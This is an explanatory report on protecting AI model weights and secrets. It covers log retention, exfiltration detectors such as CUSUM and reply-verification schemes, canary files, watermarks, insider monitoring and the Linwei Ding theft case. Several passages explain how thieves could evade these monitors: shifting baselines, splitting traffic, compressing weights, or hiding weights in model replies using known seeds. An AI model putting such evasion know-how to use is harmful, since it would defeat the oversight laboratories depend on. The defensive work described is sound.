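Comparing records in this way depends on accurate clocks. Suppose a repository whose clock is 40 minutes slow logs the first use of a stolen token at 2:50, while the laptop's records show the theft at 3:10. The token would seem to have been used before anyone stole it, and investigators might look for an earlier break-in that never happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using one trusted time source, a single date format and Coordinated Universal Time everywhere, with timestamps ideally precise to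 the millisecond.

Many organisations store their logs only in their SIEM, which CISA advises against in its architecture. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* summarises the agency's reasons: costs grow with the volume of data, and the SIEM may discard details as it loads each event. It is better to write the original record to the protected store first and send the SIEM a copy.

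### How many days of logs are enough

The number of days that investigators can't reconstruct is:

days lost = days since entry − days of logs kept

If an intruder entered 400 days ago and logs are kept for 90 days, the first 310 days of the intrusion are missing from the logs. A network that produces 5 TB of logs a day needs 450 TB of storage to keep them for 90 days and 2,000 TB to keep them for 400.

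| Logs kept for | Days lost from a 400-day intrusion | Storage at 5 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 310 | 450 TB |
| One year (US federal minimum since May 2026) | 35 | 1,825 TB |
| 400 days | 0 | 2,000 TB |
| 18 months | 0 | about 2,740 TB |
| 30 months (the 2021 US federal rule) | 0 | about 4,570 TB |

The one-year row is worse than it looks because the missing days are always the earliest. Those 35 days include the break-in and probably the theft of the first credentials. With only the later logs, investigators might see an intruder using a valid account but never learn how he got it, and so leave the same way in open. With 90 days of logs, they can't rule out that he copied a checkpoint in the second month. The laboratory then has to act as if he did, issuing warnings and delaying releases.

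Default settings often keep logs for much too short a time to cover a whole intrusion. Jackson, in *IT log and Record Retention*, describes a healthcare organisation whose activity history in Amazon's cloud went back only 90 days, although the attack had begun four months earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate says that discovery can take up to 18 months and that some malicious software waits 70 to 200 days before doing obvious harm. For an AI laboratory, 18 months is a reasonable minimum for the most valuable logs, since its likely intruders include patient spies.

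Automatic deletion also continues after staff discover an intrusion. If nobody suspends it, investigators lose the 30 oldest days of evidence during a 30-day investigation. Suspending deletion should be among the first things staff do, and it takes minutes if they have prepared.

Storage alone shouldn't deter a large laboratory, because 2,000 TB equals 1,000 checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Searching the logs is harder than storing them. According to Federal News Network (2026), federal agencies' logs became expensive to maintain and required new tools to interpret. OMB now distinguishes searchable logs, which analysts can use immediately, from retrievable ones, which need some preparation first. Reading 300 TB back from an archive at 1 gigabyte per second takes about three and a half days, which may delay the response to an intrusion.

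### What to keep in full and what to summarise

A laboratory can keep some records longer than others. Suppose 0.5 TB of the 5 TB a day comes from logins, permission changes, administrators' commands, cluster control and checkpoint reads. Keeping this part in full for 400 days takes 200 TB. Keeping the other 4.5 TB for 90 days takes 405 TB, and if staff then reduce it to summaries one-hundredth of the size, the remaining 310 days take another 14 TB. The total is 619 TB, less than a third of the 2,000 TB needed to keep everything in full for 400 days. These proportions are invented, so a laboratory should measure its own before it sets a budget.

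The contents of network traffic are the clearest case for short retention. A 10 Gbit/s connection in constant use carries 108 TB a day, so recording all of it for a year would take nearly 40,000 TB. The 2021 rule required only 72 hours of captured traffic, though it required long retention of almost everything else. A record of each connection's source, destination, time and size takes far less space and is usually enough to show that a large transfer took place.

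A good summary keeps what an investigator will want to search for later. The 2021 rule's requirements for DNS records are a useful model. For each name, agencies had to keep the times of the first and last lookups and the total number of lookups. If staff learn that a server belongs to a spy, they can use such a summary to find out when the laboratory's machines first tried to reach it, even 400 days later. For outbound traffic, a daily total for each combination of account, machine and destination would preserve the pattern of the nine-night theft in the invented case, which a single daily total for the whole network would hide.

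Every summary depends on a guess about what will matter. CISA warns in its architecture that summaries can prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate, Help Net Security reports. For example, a total of 200 checkpoint reads by one account doesn't show whether the account read one file 200 times or every part of a checkpoint once. Checkpoint reads should therefore be kept in full, along with rare events such as a new administrator account or a change to the logging settings. Routine traffic between training machines is much safer to summarise.

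Recording everything is reasonable for later investigations, because nobody knows in advance which events will matter. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that a large volume of logs can be invaluable in an investigation. But it is hard to justify sending all of them to the people watching for alerts. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* discourages logging for its own sake and advises adding sources gradually, each with a stated purpose.

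### What the US rules achieved

The US government tried keeping almost everything. After the SolarWinds intrusion, in which spies reached federal agencies through a software supplier, a 2021 rule (M-21-31) required agencies to keep nearly every type of log for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper cold storage. It sorted agencies into four tiers, from zero to three, and gave them two years to reach the top one.

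The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August deadline. It warned that the government's ability to detect and investigate attacks would remain limited until they caught up. FedTech (2024) reported that 17 were still in tier zero. That number may overstate the problem, because a single office that failed to meet one of the most important requirements was enough to put its whole agency in tier zero. The figures are also old, but news reports on the new rule in May 2026 still relied on them.

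The 2026 rule (M-26-14) cancelled the old one (M-21-31) on 22 May. OMB said the old rule had improved basic capabilities, but that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Logs must now be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The new rule replaces the long table of log types with a list of what agencies must be able to do with their logs, such as identify the account behind an action, the files it touched and how an attacker got in. CyberScoop reported that one analyst questioned cancelling the old rule before the new one's directives were in place. CISA's architecture arrived 90 days later, on schedule. Agencies must submit their plans by mid-November 2026, and it is not yet known whether they will comply better than before.

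The new rule's method suits a laboratory better than its retention periods do. Starting from the questions an investigator will ask produces a shorter and more useful list of logs than trying to record every type. But the one-year retention period is a compromise for agencies with very different budgets and risks, and it is shorter than the average BRICKSTORM stay of 393 days. The rule requires six months of searchable logs, but its scoring system lets an agency reach the "advanced" level with only three. A laboratory that copies the scoring system should require six months instead.

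The allied guidance sets no fixed retention period and leaves each organisation to decide according to its risks. It remains in use, and the 2025 companion supplements it. In April 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) made event logging one of four priority actions for any organisation.

### Logs that only the supplier can provide

An organisation that rents its systems can record only what the supplier makes available. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. These tokens let them read email without passwords in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, including email at the US State Department.

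The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its security team had written, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report. The alert used a log that recorded access to individual mail items. The department had this log because it paid for a premium version of Microsoft's service. Many other customers did not, and would have had far less chance of noticing the same intruders. The Board also found that Microsoft didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key.

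Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would provide the expanded logs to public bodies regardless of their licence. CISA says only subscribers to the premium audit service had received them before. CISA and other agencies worked with Microsoft on a six-month pilot before the logs became more widely available to federal agencies.

The State Department needed both the log and an alert that used it. A laboratory should therefore ask each cloud, code-hosting and chat supplier which events its subscription records, how long the supplier keeps them and whether the laboratory can export them to its own storage. It is better to discover a missing log when signing the contract than during an investigation, because an upgrade cannot recover events that the supplier never recorded.

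## Watching model weights and outbound traffic

An alert for stolen weights can draw mainly on logs of checkpoint reads and outbound connections. Both are hard to interpret while researchers keep copies in dozens of places and machines can send data anywhere, so much of the work is simplifying normal activity before anyone writes an alert.

### An inventory of every copy

An inventory records where each copy of the weights is, who is responsible for it, which accounts may read it and when staff will delete it. Without this record, staff can't tell whether a 2 TB file on a research machine is left over from an experiment or was put there by a thief. They can scan storage every night and investigate any copy that isn't in the inventory. The scan should also look for groups of smaller files created together, since the intruder in the invented case split the checkpoint into pieces.

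The inventory of weight copies grows quickly. A training run that saves a 2 TB checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 copies, or 4,320 TB. If staff keep one a day and delete the rest, 90 copies remain, which is enough to return to a clean checkpoint after tampering. The inventory also needs to include copies outside the research network, such as those in backups and on the servers that answer customers' requests.

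Keeping all these copies in two or three storage systems makes it easier to tell whether a read is legitimate. A training job reads the checkpoint it resumes from, and an evaluation job reads the model it tests. Software can compare each read with the scheduler's record and raise an alert if no running job accounts for it. The backup program's reads are always large, so its account needs a different check, which compares the amount it read with the amount that reached the backup store. If it read 4 TB last night and only 2 TB arrived, someone should investigate where the other 2 TB went.

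### Approved destinations and daily quotas

A list of approved destinations stops machines from connecting to any outside address that staff haven't agreed to. It is weaker when an approved address serves many customers. The intruder in the invented case rented storage from the laboratory's own cloud provider, so a rule that approved the whole provider would have let the data through. To prevent this, the rule has to name the laboratory's own storage accounts.

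A cap on outbound bandwidth limits how much a thief can take through an approved route. A cap on speed alone is hard to set because legitimate traffic comes in bursts. Suppose a laboratory sends out 100 GB a day, an average of about 9 Mbit/s, but researchers sometimes need 1 Gbit/s to deliver a large file. A cap of 1 Gbit/s would meet their needs but would also let a thief copy 2 TB in an afternoon.

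A daily quota avoids this problem. With a quota of 150 GB, researchers can still send at 1 Gbit/s for 20 minutes before the firewall blocks further transfers until somebody approves more. On an ordinary day, researchers' own transfers leave a thief at most 50 GB of the quota, so stealing 2 TB takes at least 40 days. The quota will occasionally delay a researcher with a deadline, so a laboratory needs someone on duty who can approve extra transfers. Otherwise, staff will soon ask for a quota too high to offer any protection.

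### What Anthropic has disclosed

*Activating ASL3 protections*, a May 2025 statement by the AI company Anthropic, describes "preliminary" bandwidth limits on data leaving the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would struggle to finish before being noticed. It also reported that setting the limits improved detection and response in general, because staff had to learn what was leaving the network and why.

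In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable controls and no longer called them preliminary. The list also includes a second employee's approval for access to weights, rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and central monitoring that automatically detects anomalies. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in its post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company listed the same ten controls in the next edition and redacted its caveats on six, without identifying which six.

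Neither the 2025 statement nor the February list gives the size of the cap, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take. The company has reason to keep that number from thieves. The February report puts nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, the spies a laboratory has most reason to fear, outside the controls' scope, so the controls may not stop them.

The strictest limit on outbound traffic is no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had tested some of its work in prototype isolated environments to see how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run inference systems (the servers that produce a model's replies) in isolation soon.

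### A slow theft in numbers

If a thief stays below the quota, staff have to notice the theft from the volume of traffic. Suppose the laboratory's normal traffic averages 100 GB a day with a standard deviation of 10 GB (a measure of how far a typical day falls from the average), and the daily totals follow a bell curve. Suppose also that a thief adds 10 GB a day.

The simplest alarm fires when a day's total exceeds 130 GB, three standard deviations above normal. Without a thief, this happens about once in 741 days. With the thief, the daily average is 110 GB and about 2.3% of days exceed the threshold, so the alarm takes 44 days on average to fire. By then the thief has taken 440 GB. The alarm treats each day separately, so 30 days in a row at 115 GB would not set it off.

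A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. Its score S follows this rule:

S today = the larger of 0 and [S yesterday + (today's traffic − 100)/10 − 0.5]

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. The 0.5 is an allowance of half a standard deviation. In normal times it lowers S by 0.5 a day on average, so ordinary fluctuations don't build up and S stays near zero. If traffic on the first three days of a theft is 112, 104 and 118 GB, S is 0.7, 0.6 and 1.9 on those days. During the theft S rises by 0.5 a day on average, so it should reach 5 after about ten days.

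A standard approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund confirms this estimate. If d is the thief's daily addition in standard deviations, minus the allowance, and b is the alarm threshold plus 1.166, then:

average days to alarm = (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / 2d²

For this theft, d is 0.5 and b is 6.166, which gives 10.3 days and a loss of about 100 GB. With no thief, d is −0.5, and the formula gives a false alarm about every 940 days. CUSUM is thus four times faster than the fixed alarm and raises slightly fewer false alarms. (When d is exactly zero, the average is b².)

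| Thief adds each day | Fixed alarm at 130 GB: average delay and loss | CUSUM: average delay and loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 391 days, 780 GB | 199 days, 400 GB |
| 5 GB | 161 days, 805 GB | 38 days, 190 GB |
| 10 GB | 44 days, 440 GB | 10 days, 100 GB |
| 20 GB | 6 days, 125 GB | 4 days, 80 GB |
| 30 GB | 2 days, 60 GB | 2.5 days, 75 GB |

The fixed alarm is slightly better at catching fast thefts, so it makes sense to run it alongside CUSUM. Average detection times also don't show how long the worst cases last. At 10 GB a day, one theft in ten would go undetected for more than 100 days with the fixed alarm and more than about 18 days with CUSUM.

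A thief who sends out 10 GB a day needs 200 days to steal a full 2 TB checkpoint, and even the fixed alarm has a 99% chance of firing in that time. The faster detector matters much more if the thief has less data to send, for example because he has compressed the weights.

### Where the detector fails

Real research traffic is much less regular than the traffic in this example. If a team publishes an 80 GB dataset, that day's total is 180 GB and CUSUM fires at once. After a few such alarms, staff might decide that the true standard deviation is 50 GB and adjust the detector to match. The thief's 10 GB a day is then only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the average delay grows to 199 days, by which time he has nearly all of the 2 TB. The calculation also assumes that one day's traffic doesn't depend on the day before. Before a conference deadline, traffic may run high for two weeks, and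 CUSUM can't distinguish that from a theft.

Removing irregular traffic from the daily total is better than tolerating it. If researchers register large transfers in advance, software can check that each transfer's file, destination and size match the request, then subtract it from the total. Regular flows such as backups and replies to customers can each have their own detector. The remaining traffic should be small and fairly steady, so a theft stands out more clearly.

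A theft is harder to detect when it is spread across several connections and the laboratory monitors only one. Suppose the normal 100 GB leaves through ten similar connections, and the thief divides his 10 GB equally among them. The monitored connection carries an extra 1 GB on top of its normal 10 GB, about a third of its standard deviation, and the detector takes about three months on average to catch the theft. A detector that monitors the total across all ten still takes ten days. That total has to include less obvious exits, such as management networks and links between the research network and the company's offices.

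A thief can also shift the baseline, because many monitoring systems recalculate normal traffic from the most recent weeks. If the window is 30 days and the detector misses the first month of the theft, the system will treat 110 GB as normal from then on. A thief who starts with tiny amounts and increases them slowly may never stand out. If the theft was already under way when staff first measured the baseline, the baseline includes the thief's traffic.

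Staff should therefore set the baseline from a period they have examined, and change it only when they can explain the growth. Five new research groups might well account for an extra 10 GB a day. If nobody can explain an increase, staff should investigate it, even if no single day looked unusual. This takes work every few months, and because an AI laboratory's network grows quickly, hiring will cause some false alarms.

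### What compression does to these numbers

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined how far a thief could compress weights before sending them. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later by training it further on his own machines. The researchers compressed small open models by replacing groups of weights with the closest entries from a short shared list, trained them further, and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

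Each weight started at 16 bits. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5% before compression and 54.9% after compression to 1.15 bits per weight and retraining on a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AQLM, an established method designed for running models with fewer computing resources, fell to 23.5% at the same size, which is no better than guessing. A model that started with random weights and was trained on the same data also scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

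Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model were weaker, with accuracy falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. They retrained that model on only 50 million tokens, so some of the loss may come from the shorter retraining. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and didn't test what the resulting model could do.

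If compression to 1.15 bits worked equally well on the trillion-parameter model, 2 TB would shrink to about 144 GB. At 10 GB a day, the theft would take two weeks instead of 200 days. The fixed alarm would have a 28% chance of firing before the theft was complete, and CUSUM would have roughly an 80% chance. Nobody has published a test of this compression on a model that large, but a laboratory would be unwise to set its limits assuming that a thief must copy out the full file.

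The study's own estimates are for a thief who smuggles weights out in a server's replies to users. Brown and colleagues calculate how long this would take by dividing the size of the compressed weights by the amount of data that can leave each day. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At their highest estimate of the daily leak, a thief using only text replies would need 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it. Compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from under 1% to 83%. If the average user also receives one image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to less than four.

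These times come from a formula, not a trial, and 32-fold compression goes beyond the levels the researchers tested for accuracy. The formula also assumes a detection rate of 0.1% however much the thief sends, whereas a detector such as CUSUM becomes much more likely to fire as the daily amount rises. The comparison between text and images is probably the most useful result for defenders. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights physically separate from those that send images, sound or video to users, so that the weights sit behind a low-bandwidth, text-only connection.

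Compression reduces what leaves the network, but the thief still has to read every weight first. The storage logs would record 2 TB of reads even if only 144 GB went out. Alerts on checkpoint reads therefore become more important as compression improves. Compression also takes computing time, which staff might notice on a machine that normally does something else.

The study also tested two ways to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The other defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers could undo this for a single layer with little computing, but rebuilding a whole model appeared much harder. Neither defence can yet replace a limit on outbound traffic.

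### Weights hidden in a model's own replies

A laboratory can close most routes out of its network, but it has to let out replies from servers that answer users and from evaluation clusters that return a model's answers to outside testers. These replies can read normally even with weights hidden in them, so checking the text's apparent meaning would miss the theft.

Researchers have most closely studied the defence of running the model again and comparing the replies. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. An isolated, trusted server using the same prompt, weights and seed should therefore produce the same reply, and a difference suggests that someone altered the original. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a random sample of logged replies this way. The sample has to stay secret so that an intruder can't alter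 only the replies nobody will check.

Uncompromised servers also produce differences, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. This can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The detector has to allow some of these differences, and an intruder can hide data among them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method would slow a theft about 200-fold, but that figure depends on how much difference the detector allows. Their paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. For a laboratory that checks a million tokens a day, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false flags a day, and the second about 100.

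Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this problem with a method that, like CUSUM, collects weak evidence over many replies. In their tests on four open models, between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one differing token, so a difference alone is weak evidence of exfiltration. The method gives more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. A running score starts at 1, rises after a suspicious reply and falls after others, and triggers the alarm at 200. On honest traffic the score shouldn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Another 1 in 200 allows for errors in measuring honest traffic, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the detector runs, whereas CUSUM will always raise one eventually.

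The results depend heavily on whether the intruder knows the seed. When the intruder didn't know it, the detector caught all 1,000 simulated thefts on each model, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. An intruder who knew the seed could make his changes look more like rounding errors. At the highest leak rates tested, the detector still caught every theft on two of the models within 250 replies, but caught 1.7% on the third and none on the fourth. Seeds should therefore get the same protection as passwords.

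The researchers also tried the 2025 detector as an immediate alarm that would fire at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every theft by the intruder without the seed and fired on every honest stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that the earlier paper had left open how to combine the detector's results over time, so this is a failure of only one simple way to use it. Still, a laboratory that connected the detector directly to an alarm would get no useful alerts.

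The new guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of users' requests stay the same as during calibration, so a laboratory that changes its software every week would have to recalibrate every week. The experiments used models of up to about 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones a laboratory would most want to protect.

The leaks that went undetected were very slow, at about 0.03 bits per token on the model where the detector caught nothing. If a service produced a trillion tokens a day, all from compromised servers, less than 4 GB would leak each day, and 2 TB would take about 18 months. Compressing the 2 TB to 144 GB would cut this to about five and a half weeks. Small secrets are a more immediate concern. A 256-bit key could leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, so a detector of this kind should not be the only protection for credentials on the same server.

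According to its October 2026 update, Anthropic has built a related prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its earlier plans, gives the purpose as detecting intruders who modify a model after training. The results are self-reported, and the company has not said how well the prototype would detect hidden weights.

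### Tripwires in model files

A decoy checkpoint can reveal a thief long before outbound traffic is high enough to trigger an alarm. The simplest version is a large file with a tempting name, stored beside the real weights, with an alert on any attempt to read it. If the nightly backup includes the decoy, it will set off the alert every time. Staff can make an exception for the backup program, or avoid needing one by storing the decoy outside the folders it covers.

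NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file that can trigger an alert even after it has been stolen. Staff add a few lines of code to a model file, which still works as a normal model. When somebody loads it, the code looks up a domain name that nobody has any other reason to use, and the lookup triggers the alert. If each decoy has its own domain name, the alert also shows which file the thief took and therefore which storage system they reached.

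This works only with file formats that can run code when opened, such as Python's pickle. The same feature lets an attacker plant harmful code in a model file, and NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors where possible. A laboratory can keep its real weights in a safe format and use pickle only for decoys, but a careful intruder may wonder why one checkpoint differs from the others. The intruder can also load the file on a machine with no internet connection, where the code can't send an alert. An alert on reads doesn't depend on the file format or the intruder's connection, so it should come first, with the code as an addition.

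### Watermarks that help to trace a copy

A forensic watermark is a mark hidden in a model's weights. If a suspicious model turns up, the laboratory can use the mark to check whether that model came from its own weights and from which copy, but the mark doesn't detect a theft in progress. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer to store a 128-bit message that gives the time and place of the copy, with extra bits to correct errors. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After they trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits had changed, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

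The date may be as valuable to an investigation as the proof of ownership. If the mark shows that the stolen copy was on a particular evaluation server on 3 March, investigators know which logs to search and can rule out most other routes. This works only if the laboratory gives each copy a different mark and records it in the inventory. The inventory and the key for reading the marks should be kept out of the intruder's reach, since an intruder could use them to learn which weights to change.

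A watermark is no help if the thief never lets anyone else examine the weights, and a spy agency has little reason to. A determined thief would also try much harder to remove the mark than the researchers did. They made no deliberate attempt to remove it, and their test used 1.2 million tokens, a small fraction of the 50 million to one billion that they used to repair their compressed models. A laboratory that plans to rely on watermarks should first compress and retrain a marked model in the same way, then check whether the message is still readable.

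## Noticing misuse of valid accounts

Limits on outbound traffic do little against someone who wants a short design document and has an account with permission to open it.

Most security software looks for broken rules, and a person with a valid account may not break any. The password is correct, the account has permission to read the file, and no malicious program is running.

Stolen logins are easier to notice than dishonest employees. A thief rarely shares the owner's habits, so the account may be used from a different device or country. Employees who steal work from their usual laptop and location, so only their choice of files and what they do with them can look unusual. When a North Korean IT worker is hired under a false identity, there is no earlier honest activity to compare with, because the impostor has used the account since the first day.

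### Comparing people with themselves and their colleagues

In behavioural monitoring, software counts what each account does, such as how many confidential documents it opens, how many belong to other teams and how much it copies to outside services. After several weeks it has a baseline for that person. A simple score compares each new day with it:

score = (today's count − usual count) / usual day-to-day variation

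A researcher who usually opens 20 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 8 on a day when she opens 60. That is far outside her normal range, but it may mean little if her whole team is preparing a paper. The software therefore also compares her with people who do similar work. In this invented example, three researchers each open 60 documents on the same day:

| Researcher | Usual count | Personal score | Typical count among colleagues today | Likely explanation |
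|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 8 | 65 | The team has a deadline |
| Ben | 20 | 8 | 22 | Unclear, so someone should look |
| Carla | 60 | 0 | 22 | She reviews others' work, or her copying began before the baseline did |

The personal baseline alone would flag Anna and miss Carla. Comparing them with their colleagues corrects both mistakes, but this works badly in a team of three or for a researcher whose job nobody else does. A newcomer has no personal baseline, so the software has to start with one based on people who do the same job elsewhere in the laboratory. Accounts that only automated jobs use need baselines too, and these should vary the least.

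The choice of what to count probably matters more than the formula. An engineer who steals four of the 40 documents he opens for work each day doesn't raise his reading count. If the software counts uploads to personal accounts instead, four a day will stand out in a team where most people make none.

Other signals have their own weaknesses:

- **Odd hours** count only if they are odd for that person.
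- **A new device** is good evidence of a stolen login, but a dishonest employee has no need of one.
- **Impossible travel** compares two locations. Logins 8,000 kilometres apart within two hours would require a speed of 4,000 km/h. The innocent explanation is often a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.
- **Imminent departure** gives an employee both a motive and a deadline, but the copying may have ended long before the resignation letter.

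Several signals are stronger evidence of a stolen account than one, provided they have separate causes. A researcher at a conference in Tokyo may log in from a new address, on a borrowed laptop, when it is 3 a.m. at the laboratory. A system that adds points for each signal would count three, although all three come from one trip. Since account thieves are rare, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

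### A legitimate project that looks like theft

Suppose a researcher wants to find out when a model first learned to mislead its testers. She needs one checkpoint from each day of a 90-day training run, so she reads 180 TB in a week, while her colleagues rarely open more than two checkpoints. She works at night because the GPUs are free then, and on a new workstation because the old one was too slow. She is in a hurry because she leaves for a university post next month. On Friday she compresses 40 GB of results and sends them to her future co-author.

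Her week includes bulk reads, odd hours, a new device, an imminent departure and a large outbound transfer. Staff can check much of her story without questioning her. The scheduler should show a job for each read, and her project plan should include a reason for using 90 checkpoints. But a thief could register the same project as cover. The size of the transfer doesn't rule out theft either, because 40 GB could be a large piece of a heavily compressed checkpoint, which might occupy only 144 GB. Somebody who understands her research has to open the files and confirm that they contain measurements.

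That takes perhaps an hour. It is better to do it before anyone confronts her, because she will remember an accusation even if the security team apologises.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, and his job entitled him to read confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, GPU systems and networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

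The government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages. Even 14,000 pages would add little network traffic. At a generous megabyte per page, they come to 14 GB, or about 40 MB a day over 346 days. Outbound traffic at the laboratory in the earlier CUSUM example varied by 10 GB from day to day, so no detector that tracked only total volume would have caught him.

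According to the indictment, Google logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors and records certain transfers into and out of the network. It also collected badge scans, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which software and analysts regularly checked. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, an "Impossible Location Signal" alerted the security team.

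Ding copied text from the documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors say this helped him evade immediate detection. They don't explain why, but a PDF made from pasted text would probably lack the file name or label that a system might use to recognise a confidential document.

Google caught a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, or that he had founded a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then suspended his access, searched his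 network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload. Google could reconstruct the theft only because its records went back that far. If it had kept logs for 18 months, it would have lost the records of the first 39 days of uploading, and if it had kept them for one year, it would have lost the first 222 of the 346 days.

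By 8 December, Google knew that Ding had sent company files to a personal account, and the records that exposed his earlier theft already existed. Searching his full history that day would have uncovered the rest three weeks sooner. The delay may have mattered because, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving the company, which was after he signed the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. A laboratory that confirms one improper upload should search the account's whole history before accepting an explanation. It should do the same whenever someone with access to valuable secrets resigns, since Ding's main series of uploads had ended almost eight months before his resignation.

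In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that the prosecution was turning Google's employee rules into criminal law.

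Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended, while uploading the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions remained, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less a day. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding.

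So the theft has been proved, subject to that appeal, but the espionage has not. Google could date the uploads from its logs, but couldn't tell from them what Ding intended at the time. Analysts who write up a suspicious account should describe only its activity, since a guess about motive may be wrong and will bias whoever reads the file next.

### Ideas that leave no log entry

Some insiders take far less than Ding did. Peter Williams stole eight secret methods of exploiting software flaws from his employer, an American defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). An alert for bulk copying would not catch someone who takes eight items over three or four years.

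An employee can also leak an idea without copying anything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, lists 44 attack vectors, or techniques an outsider could use to obtain an insight, in nine categories. They include stolen credentials, software flaws, bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Most of the vectors come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, but six are new, including drawing an idea out of someone in conversation, learning it from a former employee and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

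The study relied on 20 experts, who judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers. They consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning the collection of secrets through people. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. These are the opinions of a small group, not a count of real leaks, but a laboratory's logs clearly don't record what its researchers say in conversations outside work.

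Monitoring can still catch some of the preparation. An employee who wants to sell another team's idea has to learn it first, and reading about it leaves records. The person who had the idea doesn't need to read anything, so comparing his activity with a baseline wouldn't reveal him.

Misuse can also go unnoticed when it happens through an AI assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the code may reveal information to a user who lacks permission to see it. If the logs show only that the assistant read a file, the user's own record shows nothing unusual. The laboratory needs to log who asked the question and what the assistant returned, and to include both in that person's baseline.

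Because monitoring misses so much, the study makes compartmentalisation its central principle. This means dividing information so that fewer people and machines hold a complete insight. It defines five cumulative security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker:

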